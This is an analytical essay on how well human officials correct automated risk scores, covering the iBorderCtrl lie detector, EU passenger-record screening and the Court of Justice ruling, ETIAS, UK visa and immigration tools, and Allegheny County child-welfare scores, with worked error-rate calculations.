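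In the first stage, before the journey, the traveller uploaded her passport, visa and proof of funds, then answered questions from a computer-animated guard while her webcam filmed her face, as Meyer (2018) described in *AI Lie Detector?*. For the pilot tests, Crockett, Stoklas and colleagues (2018) planned an interview of 16 questions lasting less than two and a half minutes, in *Adapted Psychological Profiling Verses the Right to an Explainable Decision*.

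At the border, a guard scanned a code from the interview, took the traveller's fingerprints and compared her face with her passport. The guard's tablet showed a score out of 100 for her truthfulness, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers*. A separate program combined the lie detector's result with the other checks and showed green to proceed, amber for a second check or red for refusal. Low-risk travellers were to get a shorter examination, so a guard would still see a traveller who had fooled the lie detector but would spend less time checking her.

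The lie detector, called Silent Talker, tracked 38 features of the face, such as whether the left eye was half closed or the skin was reddening. For each second of video, a neural network turned these features into a number between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer was the average over its *n* usable seconds:

*D* = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*.

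The system classed an average score of +0.05 or more as deceptive, −0.05 or less as truthful, and anything between as unknown. Suppose a traveller answers for ten seconds, and the network scores six of those seconds at +0.4 and the other four at −0.4. The average is 0.08, so the system classes her answer as deceptive.

### Thirty-two people and a suitcase

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues trained the detector on 32 volunteers (*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, 2018). Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday things and answered questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative, and an accomplice of the researchers put a forbidden item in their luggage, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Everyone then answered 13 questions from a still picture of a guard.

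In a first test, the detector was right about 97% of the time, but it had trained on other moments from the same people's interviews. For a fairer test, the researchers trained the detector on 30 volunteers and tested it on two others, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times. Average accuracy was 75.55% for the truthful volunteers and 73.66% for the deceptive ones.

Individual results varied widely around those averages. The detector classified one deceptive volunteer correctly only 10% of the time and five others 100% of the time. With only nine people and such varied results, the margin of error on the 73.66% is about 26 percentage points either way, which doesn't quite rule out guessing. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little data and too few women and non-Europeans, and described the work as a first stage. Meyer reported that the team hoped to reach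 85%.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, argue that the network probably learned peculiarities of its few volunteers instead of general signs of lying. The data contained more than 86,000 one-second records, but these came from 32 people, and one second of a person's face looks much like the next. The fall in accuracy from 97% to about 75% on people outside the training data fits this explanation.

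Their other main objection is that the system assumes facial movements reveal a mental state, the mental state reveals a lie, and the lie reveals a risk to the border. But fear is not a reliable sign of lying, because an honest traveller may be frightened of officials and a smuggler who is sure he will not be caught may stay calm. The developers reply that they do not depend on any single expression or on a theory of why it occurs, because the network learns which combinations go with lying. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, accept that a disputed theory need not matter if the detector is accurate enough. The thin evidence on accuracy is therefore the more serious problem.

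### A truthful traveller with a score of 48

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 before crossing from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the detector marked four answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned the details only after filing a data access request, since the project did not normally show travellers their results.

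One traveller's result cannot establish an error rate, but hers is about what the developers' own figures predict. If the detector wrongly marks 24.45% of truthful answers as false, an honest person who answers 16 questions will have an average of 3.9 marked false. Some travellers would face more errors than others. Among the nine truthful volunteers, the detector was right 100% of the time about three and only 38% of the time about another. An honest traveller whose face resembles that volunteer's could have many answers marked false on every trip.

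The false result did not harm her because the policeman decided not to search or question her further. His decision is weak evidence that he recognised the error, because he might equally have been busy or have regarded the whole thing as a trial.

Accounts of who took part in these trials conflict. *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (Warin, 2019) reported that for nine months travellers at three borders could choose to do the interview. The European Commission, answering a *Parliamentary question* (2020), said the project had reported testing only its own staff and had never planned to pilot a working system. The reporter's experience is hard to reconcile with the Commission's answer.

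### One deceiver in a thousand

Suppose 100,000 people do the interview and one in a thousand is a deceiver. Nobody knows the true proportion, but most travellers have nothing to hide. Suppose also that the developers' accuracy figures hold for whole travellers, although they measured how much of each volunteer's interview the detector got right. It would flag about 74 of the 100 deceivers and 24.45% of the 99,900 truthful travellers, which is about 24,400 people. The chance that a flagged traveller is a deceiver is

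(0.7366 × 0.001) / (0.7366 × 0.001 + 0.2445 × 0.999) ≈ 0.003.

So 99.7% of the people flagged would be telling the truth. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik did the same calculation and tried other proportions of deceivers. If one traveller in 20 were a deceiver, 86% of those flagged would still be truthful. Deceivers would make up half of the flagged group only if about a quarter of all travellers were lying. Even at the hoped-for 85% accuracy, 99.4% of flagged travellers would be truthful if one traveller in a thousand were a deceiver.

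The detector would still do better than picking people at random. One flagged traveller in about 330 would be a deceiver, compared with one in 1,000 overall. It might therefore help a guard choose whom to question, provided that the guard could then tell the 74 deceivers from the 24,400 truthful travellers.

### What the guard could examine again

The project responded to worries about errors by saying that the deceit score was one input among several. Crockett and colleagues call iBorderCtrl a "human in the loop system" that advises guards, who "ultimately have the final say". This fairly describes the guard's legal power. But their paper also lists reducing the "subjective control" of human agents among the system's aims, and a guard can correct a lie detector only by using her own judgement.

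The other inputs do not help much with this error. Fingerprints and a face comparison can show that a traveller is the person named in her passport, but they cannot show whether she really plans to visit her sister for two weeks, so even a perfect match does not show whether the detector was right to flag her answer about the visit.

When a passport gate rejects a traveller, an officer can compare the face with the photograph, but a guard has no comparable way to check a deceit score. After the interview, the system was to send the project's database the scores and about one second of video frames, which were intended for face matching. A guard who wanted to know why an answer had scored badly would not have found a recording of it there. Even a recording would not have shown how the network had combined 38 features into one number.

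Crockett and colleagues tried to make the detector's reasoning readable by training a second kind of model on the same data, a decision tree, which produces rules that people can read. The best tree had 1,072 rules. The example they print has 12 conditions, such as the movement of the right eye and the degree of blushing, and they concede that even experts could not say precisely what such rules mean. For comparison, they built a tree for bank loans that had 27 rules. One rule rejected applicants who had been with the bank for two years or less, had been in their job for under a year and lived in rented housing. A bank clerk could check each of those facts and correct a wrong one, whereas the border guard had no similar fact to check.

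### How well people detect lies

Without a way to review the score, the guard could form her own view by watching and listening to the traveller. People are poor at detecting lies this way. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, and recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.2 by the formula used earlier for faces, compared with about 2.6 for the passport officers in the live test in Sydney.

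Evidence is mixed on whether professionals are better at detecting lies. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, cite evidence that police experience does not significantly improve accuracy. Minkin and Brandner cite a study in which trained parole officers were right 76.7% of the time, slightly more often than the iBorderCtrl detector. They argue that a detector is justified only if it outperforms human experts, because otherwise it adds nothing and may mislead a guard.

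The table applies both figures to the travellers flagged in the example, on the assumption that the parole officers judged truths and lies equally accurately.

| Guard's accuracy | Truthful travellers released | Truthful travellers held | Deceivers held | Deceivers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person (61% of truths, 47% of lies) | 14,900 | 9,500 | 35 | 39 |
| Trained parole officer (76.7% of both) | 18,700 | 5,700 | 57 | 17 |

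The average guard would release most of the truthful travellers but also more than half of the deceivers. About one in 275 of the people she still held would be a deceiver, only slightly better than the one in 330 before her review. If she were as good as the parole officers, about one in 100 would be a deceiver and the rest would be innocent.

Both rows are probably too favourable because they rest on the assumption that the guard's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Bond and DePaulo found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. An honest traveller who badly needs to cross the border might therefore look like a liar to both the camera and the guard. Automation bias could make this worse, since the guard knows the detector's result.

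### When people can overrule a lie detector

Experiments on written statements suggest that people often reject a lie detector's accusations. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020), volunteers described a real or invented plan for the coming week, and a program judged from the wording whether each plan was true. This resembles asking travellers about their trips, although the program analysed text instead of faces. Other participants then saw the program's estimate on a slider and could move it freely.

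| Who judged the statements | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 60% | 76% | 69% |
| People who could overrule it | 76% | 25% | 51% |
| People who never saw its estimate | 78% | 24% | 50% |

People who could overrule the program cleared more truth-tellers, but they called 25% of the lies and 24% of the truths deceptive. Their answers therefore barely depended on whether a statement was true. Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute this to truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are honest.

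At a border with 100,000 travellers, 100 of them deceivers, the program alone would wrongly accuse about 40,000 truthful people and miss 24 deceivers. Such reviewers would reduce the false accusations to about 24,000 but miss 75 deceivers. Clearing three-quarters of travellers at random would do about as well. An agency that counted only false accusations would record 16,000 corrections, and the reviewers could look very successful.

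People did no better than the program on borderline cases, although human review of such cases looks more promising in face matching. Kleinberg and Verschuere found that, on the 101 statements the program was least certain about, it was right 56% of the time and people who could overrule it were right 49% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues found a similar problem with a more accurate system. They showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, along with verdicts from an imaginary AI that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. With the worse AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. People's judgments differed most from the AI's when it was most confident that someone was lying. The researchers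 suggest this may be because accusing a person of lying has negative social consequences.

That might bother a border guard less, since suspicion is part of her job. She might also dislike being corrected. In *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?* (2013), Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues had 178 professionals, 44 of them from Frontex, use a system to help them judge whether someone was lying. The system immediately contradicted their judgments. The researchers concluded that the professionals felt threatened. An exercise meant to reduce this feeling made them more objective about the system but no more accurate.

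Guards have better methods than watching someone's manner. Loconte and colleagues report that people can detect lies with about 70% accuracy when they use structured questioning and pay attention to evidence. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a visitor who says she will take the Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. A guard could also telephone the hotel or the sister. These methods can expose a lie or clear an honest traveller, but they amount to a new investigation, which the guard could carry out just as well without the score. At ten minutes each, questioning everyone flagged in the example would take about 4,100 hours.

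### Whether a reviewer could know the error rate

A guard who cannot check a particular score could still decide how much weight to give it if she knew how often such scores were wrong. The only published accuracy figures come from the developers' small laboratory tests. AlgorithmWatch reports that the results of the border pilots were still unavailable more than five years after the project ended, although the Commission had promised public reports in 2020.

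Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued in 2019 for documents on the technology's ethics, legality and results. EU Reporter explains that the EU's General Court ordered the release of general evaluations of such technology, but not those specific to iBorderCtrl. Breyer lost his appeal in 2023, and the courts gave the partners' commercial interests priority over disclosure. In the released documents, the project's research agency had blacked out the passages on false positives, false negatives and proposed risk thresholds.

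The partners may have told guards more than they told the public. But even they would have struggled to measure errors at a real border, where nobody gives travellers a script and records who is lying. If a guard releases a traveller with a score of 48 and she visits her sister as planned, the guard will probably never find out.

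## Manual review of flagged air passengers in the European Union

Officers who review flagged air passengers for European governments can see why the software flagged someone and check that reason against other records, whereas an iBorderCtrl guard had no way to check a deceit score. In 2018 and 2019, the officers reviewing air passengers discarded more than four out of five of the software's results, which is some of the best evidence from a working border system that officers correct automated errors.

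### How a booking becomes a hit

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record, or PNR. It may contain the itinerary, contact details, travel agency, method of payment, seat number and baggage information. Passengers supply this information themselves, and nobody verifies it. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the records to a national office called a passenger information unit. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's early years, the records arrive 48 to 24 hours before departure. The units may use them only against terrorism and serious crime, not for ordinary immigration control. Yang and colleagues point out that the units screen EU citizens as well as foreigners.

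Software checks each record in two ways. It searches for the passenger in databases of people and objects that authorities are seeking, and it compares the booking with criteria that the unit has set in advance. The criteria describe how offenders tend to travel. National authorities told the European Commission that they look for tickets from agencies that traffickers use, routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. If either check finds a match, the software reports a hit.

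An officer in the unit must then examine the hit by hand. If she discards it, the passenger travels as usual and probably never hears of it. If she confirms it, the unit sends the case to the police or another authority, which decides what to do.

Suppose a passenger has the same name as a woman wanted for fraud. The officer compares their dates of birth, finds that the wanted woman is thirty years older, and discards the hit. A hit from the criteria takes more work to check. In one case the European Commission describes, the criteria flagged a passenger as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp. The passenger's travel history showed many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to hide the final destination. The authorities later confirmed that the passenger had links to a violent extremist group.

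### The figures for 2018 and 2019

The European Commission published the share of passengers whom the software flagged and the share still flagged after review. The table shows both as numbers per 100,000 passengers.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 250 | 590 |
| Left after an officer's review | 40 | 110 |
| Discarded by officers | 210 | 480 |
| Share of hits discarded | 84% | 81% |
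| Never flagged | 99,750 | 99,410 |

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) relied on these figures in *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19, which began when a Belgian human rights organisation of that name challenged Belgium's passenger-data law. The Court said that "at least five out of six" hits (83.3%) proved incorrect on review, which fits 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019. "More than four in five" is accurate for both years, and the difference does not affect the Court's reasoning.

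*Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports a similar pattern in Germany, where automated comparisons produced many matches, but far fewer were confirmed.

Officers discarded about four in five of the software's hits in 2019, so they were not simply approving its results. The software is much less accurate than a passport gate, which gives officers more errors to correct. If every discarded hit was false and every confirmed hit was correct, 81% of the results that reached an officer were wrong. Officers therefore had few correct results to overrule, whereas people in the face-matching experiments did harm by overruling a system that was nearly always right.

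Counting all errors equally would make the review look too easy. An officer who discarded every hit in 2019 would have corrected 480 errors per 100,000 passengers and created at most 110, so she would have reduced the total number of errors while making the screening useless. The review is worth having only if the officer can tell which hits to keep.

### What nobody has counted

The published figures do not show whether officers kept the right hits, because the only evidence that a hit was false is that an officer discarded it. Suppose that 20 of the 590 people flagged in 2019 were real criminals. A careful unit might have passed on all 20 along with 90 innocent people. A unit that picked 110 hits at random would have reported the same percentages but passed on only about four of the criminals.

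Real officers must do far better than random choice, because a same-name hit is easy to judge. But the percentages combine database hits with hits from the criteria, which are harder to judge, so they don't show how well officers handled the latter. An agency could measure this by having a second group of officers review a sample of discarded hits without knowing the first group's decisions.

A confirmed hit does not mean that the passenger has done anything wrong, and some of the 110 people passed on were probably innocent too. The European Commission writes that manual review ensures the "elimination" of false matches, but its figures do not support so strong a claim.

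A larger gap is that nobody looks further at the data of passengers whom the software never flagged, who make up more than 99% of the total. The European Commission presents this as a safeguard. It does protect privacy, but it also means that no officer can correct a false acceptance among these passengers. The Court of Justice acknowledged that the software might miss people, but had no figure for how many.

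The misspelt and badly transliterated names that Forti found in European databases can cause automated checks to flag the wrong person and miss another. Criteria can also miss people because they describe offenders whom the police already understand. After arresting some drug smugglers, one unit wrote criteria that later led to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin. A smuggler who books in a way that nobody has seen before would not match those criteria.

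The police may later come across a missed passenger and ask the unit for stored records. *Passenger data at German police* reports that in 2019 the German federal criminal police received almost 700 such requests from other German authorities and 164 from abroad. These searches can help solve a crime, but the police must already have a reason to look. Checking a random sample of unflagged passengers would measure the misses more directly, but it would mean investigating people nobody suspects, and the Court of Justice requires new circumstances before a unit reassesses someone after a flight.

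The European Commission defends the program with 13 case studies, several of which end in arrests. They show that the screening sometimes finds dangerous people, and a few concern people previously unknown to the police. The European Data Protection Board replied that, without further details, these cases could not establish in general that the program was necessary and proportionate. Successes chosen by the authorities also can't show how often the software or the officers failed.

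### What the Court demanded of reviewers

The Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It accepted that false hits and possible misses limited the program's value, and held that the program's suitability essentially depended on the manual review working properly. The manual review was therefore part of the legal justification for screening everyone, so the lack of evidence on its accuracy matters more.

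National governments must give the units enough staff and equipment, and clear rules for the review. The rules must include objective criteria that help an officer decide whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If the officer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the case on. The officer therefore doesn't have to prove that the passenger is innocent before discarding a hit.

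The unit must keep records of the automated processing and of the officer's review, so that others can check whether both were lawful. When the police or another authority receives a case, it may not base a decision that seriously affects the passenger on the software's result alone. If the officer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authority must prefer the officer's conclusion.

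Officers must also look for discrimination. The criteria may not use race, religion or other protected characteristics, and neutrally worded criteria may not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. An officer reviewing a single file can hardly detect this. If a rule about a certain route mostly flags people of one ethnic origin, each hit may look reasonable by itself. The unit would have to compare many hits, which is another use for the records.

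The Court also said that units must update their screening criteria regularly and use their experience from manual review to reduce false hits. As at the British gates, they have to correct the system as well as the individual case, or it could flag the same innocent passenger on every flight.

A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not show her the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. The passenger must be able to do so too, unless state security is at risk. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that this seems to oblige authorities to tell people about confirmed hits, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required. It adds that the Court never said how many false hits would be too many.

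It is unclear how fully governments follow these rules. The European Commission found in 2020 that every member state's law required officers to verify hits. But three states had not fully adopted the rules on what the records must contain, and one had not required units to make those records available to the supervisory authority. Much of the information about practice came from a questionnaire that the national authorities filled in themselves. The figures on discarded hits predate the judgment, so they can't show whether its requirements improved the review.

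### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court of Justice took this to exclude self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review.

The Court's main reason was that the officer might be unable to find out why such a program had reported a hit. If the software reports that a passenger shares a name with a wanted man, the officer knows what to check. If it reports only that the passenger resembles past smugglers in some combination of 200 details, she doesn't know which fact might be wrong or which innocent explanation would matter. She could accept the hit, discard it or investigate further, but she couldn't review how the software had produced it. The Court thought this could make the manual review pointless. It could also prevent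 a passenger from showing in court that the result was discriminatory.

This argument is more convincing for passenger screening than for face matching, where an officer can compare the two faces herself. Nothing in a booking directly shows whether someone is a smuggler, so the officer has little to examine besides the reasons for the hit.

The rule has a drawback, because a program that learned from each day's discarded hits might flag fewer innocent people than fixed criteria do. Four out of five hits are discarded, so accuracy could improve a lot. The judgment also leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a program that learns from past data and then stays fixed. Such a program would not change its own criteria, but an officer might find its hits as hard to understand as those of a program that keeps learning.

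### Facts, time and a separate unit

Passenger screening avoids several of the problems officers have with faces and lies. When a passenger is flagged because of a matching name, the officer can usually tell from a date of birth or passport number whether the match is correct. The European Commission notes that units can check bookings against contact details, frequent-flyer data and passport information. But airlines collect passport information only at check-in, so an officer who starts a day earlier may have to wait for the most useful facts.

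Hits from the criteria are less clear-cut. An officer can establish that a passenger chose an expensive, roundabout route, but she can't infer the reason from that alone. The Court of Justice tried to help by requiring the criteria to take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. Even so, reviewing these hits calls for more judgement, and the officer may make the same mistake as the people who wrote the criteria.

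The officer who reviews a flagged passenger may have a day to do it, a clear advantage over a passport officer, who has seconds and a queue waiting. The software also flags few enough people for a unit to examine each one. At ten minutes a hit, reviewing the 590 hits per 100,000 passengers in 2019 would take about 98 hours, compared with about 4,100 hours for everyone flagged in the iBorderCtrl illustration.

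The unit is separate from the officers at the airport, and no other authority has direct access to its data. Its staff don't have to keep a queue moving or tell a traveller to her face that they suspect her. They also correct most false hits before anyone stops the passenger, whereas a genuine traveller whom a passport gate rejects loses some time before an officer lets her in.

The separation does not make the two human decisions independent. A police officer who receives a confirmed hit may trust it more because a colleague has checked it, just as the Maryland volunteers followed verdicts they thought came from a person. The officer in the unit also sees the software's result before she begins her review.

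The rate of false hits could make a reviewer more or less careful. Reviewers confirm roughly one hit in five or six, so they see cases worth passing on far more often than a passport officer sees an impostor, and they should be less likely to forget that such cases exist. But after discarding five hits in a row, a reviewer may look less carefully at the sixth.

### ETIAS

The EU plans a similar arrangement for visitors who do not need a visa. According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require them to apply online before travelling to 30 European countries. Applicants will give their name and passport details and answer questions about their education, occupation, criminal convictions and stays in conflict zones.

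Software will compare each application with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds nothing, it will approve the application automatically. Most applications should take only minutes, according to Politis' *ETIAS Delayed Again With No New Launch Date*. If the software finds a hit, an officer in a national ETIAS unit must review the application and approve or refuse it.

The EU had planned to launch ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026 but dropped that date. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told member states before an October summit that it would start in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* (2026). The Commission had not set an exact date, and travellers could not yet apply, so there are no figures on how many applications will produce hits or how many of those hits officers will reject.

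ETIAS officers will have some of the same advantages as those in the passenger information units. They will work from a file, away from the border, and can check whether an applicant is really the person on a watchlist. But ETIAS looks for a wider range of dangers, which Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes as security, migration and health risks. An officer can't verify a prediction that someone will overstay the way she can verify a passport number. Yang and colleagues note that the watchlist includes people whom the authorities expect to commit serious crimes. Even after correctly identifying an applicant, an officer may therefore still have to judge a prediction.

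The indicators could also repeat the problem of hidden discrimination. Statewatch reports that the system's fundamental rights board listed nationality and city of residence among the indicators that ETIAS should not use, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board gave the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. An indicator for people from Detroit would mostly single out African Americans, even though it didn't use race.

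It is not yet clear whether officers will always know the reason for a hit. eu-LISA, the agency that builds ETIAS, has said that the system may use AI, and Statewatch argues that some possible uses would conflict with the judgment on passenger records. EU information systems that start before 2 August 2027 need not comply with the monitoring and oversight rules of the EU's AI Act until at least the end of 2030, so the launch date of ETIAS may matter. The Ligue des droits humains has also brought a new case challenging Belgium's broad definition of a security risk under ETIAS.

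Officers in the national units will not see applications that produce no hit. If a dangerous applicant is missing from the databases, or is listed under a misspelt name, and fits none of the indicators, the system will approve him within minutes. The authorisation can last three years and cover many trips, though border guards will still check his passport and the other conditions of entry each time he arrives.

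## Visa and immigration caseworkers given a computed score

Visa officials usually decide every application, including those the software rates as harmless, whereas officers who screen air passengers open a file only when the software reports a hit. A visa official therefore sees both the applications wrongly flagged and those wrongly rated harmless, but the rating can influence how closely the official looks.

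Visa and immigration caseworkers mostly work from documents. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, Britain's visa directorate processed about 2.9 million applications to enter the country in 2015/16, and had spent almost a decade moving decisions into fewer centres. An official at one of these centres may decide an application from a form, some bank statements and an employer's letter, without ever meeting the applicant.

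### The British streaming tool

Until August 2020, the Home Office sorted visa applications with software called the streaming tool. It gave each applicant a red, amber or green risk rating, as UKAuthority's *Home Office shelves visa streaming algorithm* reported. According to The Justice Gap, the Home Office refused to publish the full method but admitted that the rating depended partly on nationality. The Justice Gap also understood that officials had sorted countries this way before they had the software.

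The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) gives the two grounds for the challenge as unlawful discrimination and irrationality.

The second ground concerned a feedback loop. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), by Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented JCWI, explains that applicants of "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be refused, and that the Home Office then used the refusals to justify keeping those nationalities on the suspect list. JCWI also argued that the tool promoted confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for existing beliefs, because the Home Office encouraged officials to rely on the rating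 when deciding the application itself.

The Home Office suspended the tool on 7 August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on whether the ratings had misled officials. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020) reports that the Home Office promised to finish redesigning the tool by 30 October and to assess the effects on equality and data protection. Its solicitors wrote that the redesign did not mean the Home Secretary accepted the allegations, according to TNW (2020).

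### How a rating can produce its own evidence

A feedback loop can arise even if every official is fair. Suppose a visa office receives 1,000 applications from each of two countries, and 100 in each group have a real problem, such as a forged bank statement. The software rates one country red and the other green. Officials check red files closely and find 80% of the problems, but they also refuse 5% of honest applicants over some innocent oddity. They check green files quickly, find 30% of the problems and refuse 1% of honest applicants.

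| | Rated red | Rated green |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a real problem | 100 | 100 |
| Problems found | 80 | 30 |
| Honest applicants refused | 45 | 9 |
| Total refused | 125 | 39 |
| Problem applications granted | 20 | 70 |

The red country now has more than three times as many refusals, although its applicants were no riskier. If *q* is the share of applications with a real problem, *d* the chance that an official finds it and *w* the chance that she refuses an honest applicant, the refusal rate is

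*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *w*.

Closer scrutiny raises *d* and *w*, so the refusal rate goes up even when *q* stays the same. If the office uses refusals to update its ratings, the red country will keep its red rating.

An audit of individual decisions could easily miss this. A manager who reread the 125 red refusals would find good grounds for 80 of them and might conclude that the rating worked well. That audit would leave out the 70 problem applications that were rated green and granted. An official saw each of those files but had little reason to examine it closely.

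Confirmation bias would widen the difference, because an official who expects trouble may treat an unexplained deposit as suspicious in a red file and ignore it in a green one. Hiding the colour from her would reduce that bias, but the loop would continue if red files still got more of her time. The office could find out whether the countries really differ by giving a random sample of files from each country the same full check, with no rating attached. If they do differ, spending more time on the riskier group may be a sensible use of staff, though it could still be unlawful discrimination.

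In the Netherlands, the score determines how much scrutiny an applicant gets. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed in 2023 that the Dutch foreign ministry had been scoring applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, using details including nationality, gender and age. Applicants with high scores went to an "intensive track", which could mean further investigation and a longer wait. An official still made the decision, but after an investigation that low-scoring applicants did not face.

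### IPIC and the choice to accept or reject

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends what immigration enforcement staff should do next. Some units began using it around 2020, according to PublicTechnology's *Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (2023).

ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes Home Office evidence on how IPIC works. IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff receive them in ranked order. Staff then accept a recommendation if the action is appropriate and reject it if not.

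The official is more like an officer who reviews hits than like a visa official, because a case that the rules wrongly leave out may not reach her. The Home Office says it checks its data and rules once a year by taking a random sample from a feature or rule. That could reveal a badly written rule, but it is not the same as checking whether staff accepted the right recommendations.

Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training materials and other internal documents after a year of requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group reports that officials must explain why when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with heavy caseloads from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

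It is reasonable to worry that officials will reject fewer recommendations if they must explain rejections but not acceptances. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and needs three minutes to write each explanation. If she rejects half of them, she spends an hour and a half on explanations, and if she accepts them all, she spends none. The extra work would make her want stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation. She would be most likely to accept a recommendation against her own judgment in doubtful cases, where a second opinion is most useful.

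Officials have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. An official who accepts a recommendation in the morning and learns in the afternoon that the person is seriously ill may therefore find it harder to reverse her decision than if she had rejected the recommendation. The documents do not establish how often this happens.

The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that staff must still enter an accepted action in the main casework system before it takes effect. If the same official enters the action, accepting a recommendation may take more work overall than rejecting it, and she gets another chance to notice a mistake. If a colleague enters it, that colleague may assume that somebody has already checked the case.

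Requiring officials to explain rejections can also discourage them from rejecting sound recommendations on a whim, and a manager who reads 50 similar explanations may discover that a rule is faulty. The Home Office could keep these benefits and make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal by also requiring a short reason for acceptances, or for a random sample of them. Officials might paste in the same sentence each time, so somebody would have to read the reasons.

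The two sides also disagree about what IPIC is used for. The Home Office says that it does not use the rules in decisions on visa applications, removal directions or immigration bail. Privacy International says that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant or refuse anything. Both accounts could be accurate, since software can put a person's bail case first in the queue without proposing a decision. But the Home Office also says that accepting a recommendation means that the immigration action is appropriate, so a caseworker who accepts one is judging the case as well as its place in the queue.

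The ICO accepted the Home Office's description and cited the redacted user guides as support. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, and did not test how carefully staff review recommendations. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) describes its August 2025 complaint to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used for electronic monitoring. More recently, after an Open Rights Group report criticised IPIC and other tools, the Home Office again said that AI does not replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

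### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best field evidence on whether officials can correct a computed score comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the case Green cites. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" a case (send a social worker to investigate).

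In August 2016 the county gave these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child in a case, one statistical model estimated the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another estimated the risk of another call about the child. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the case. If a child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

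The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated what the screen should have shown and compared it with what workers did. The fault had created a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to show workers false scores deliberately in real abuse cases.

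The analysis covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that workers were legally required to investigate. The workers paid attention to the tool. They chose to investigate about 45% of cases both before and after, but they chose different kinds of cases. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of all cases that showed the mandatory label, but 57% of those where the label was a mistake. Although they followed more than half of the wrong labels, they overruled 43%, which required a supervisor's agreement each time. This is encouraging evidence that people will sometimes overrule a tool even when disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, because getting a supervisor's approval is probably more trouble than typing an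 explanation into IPIC.

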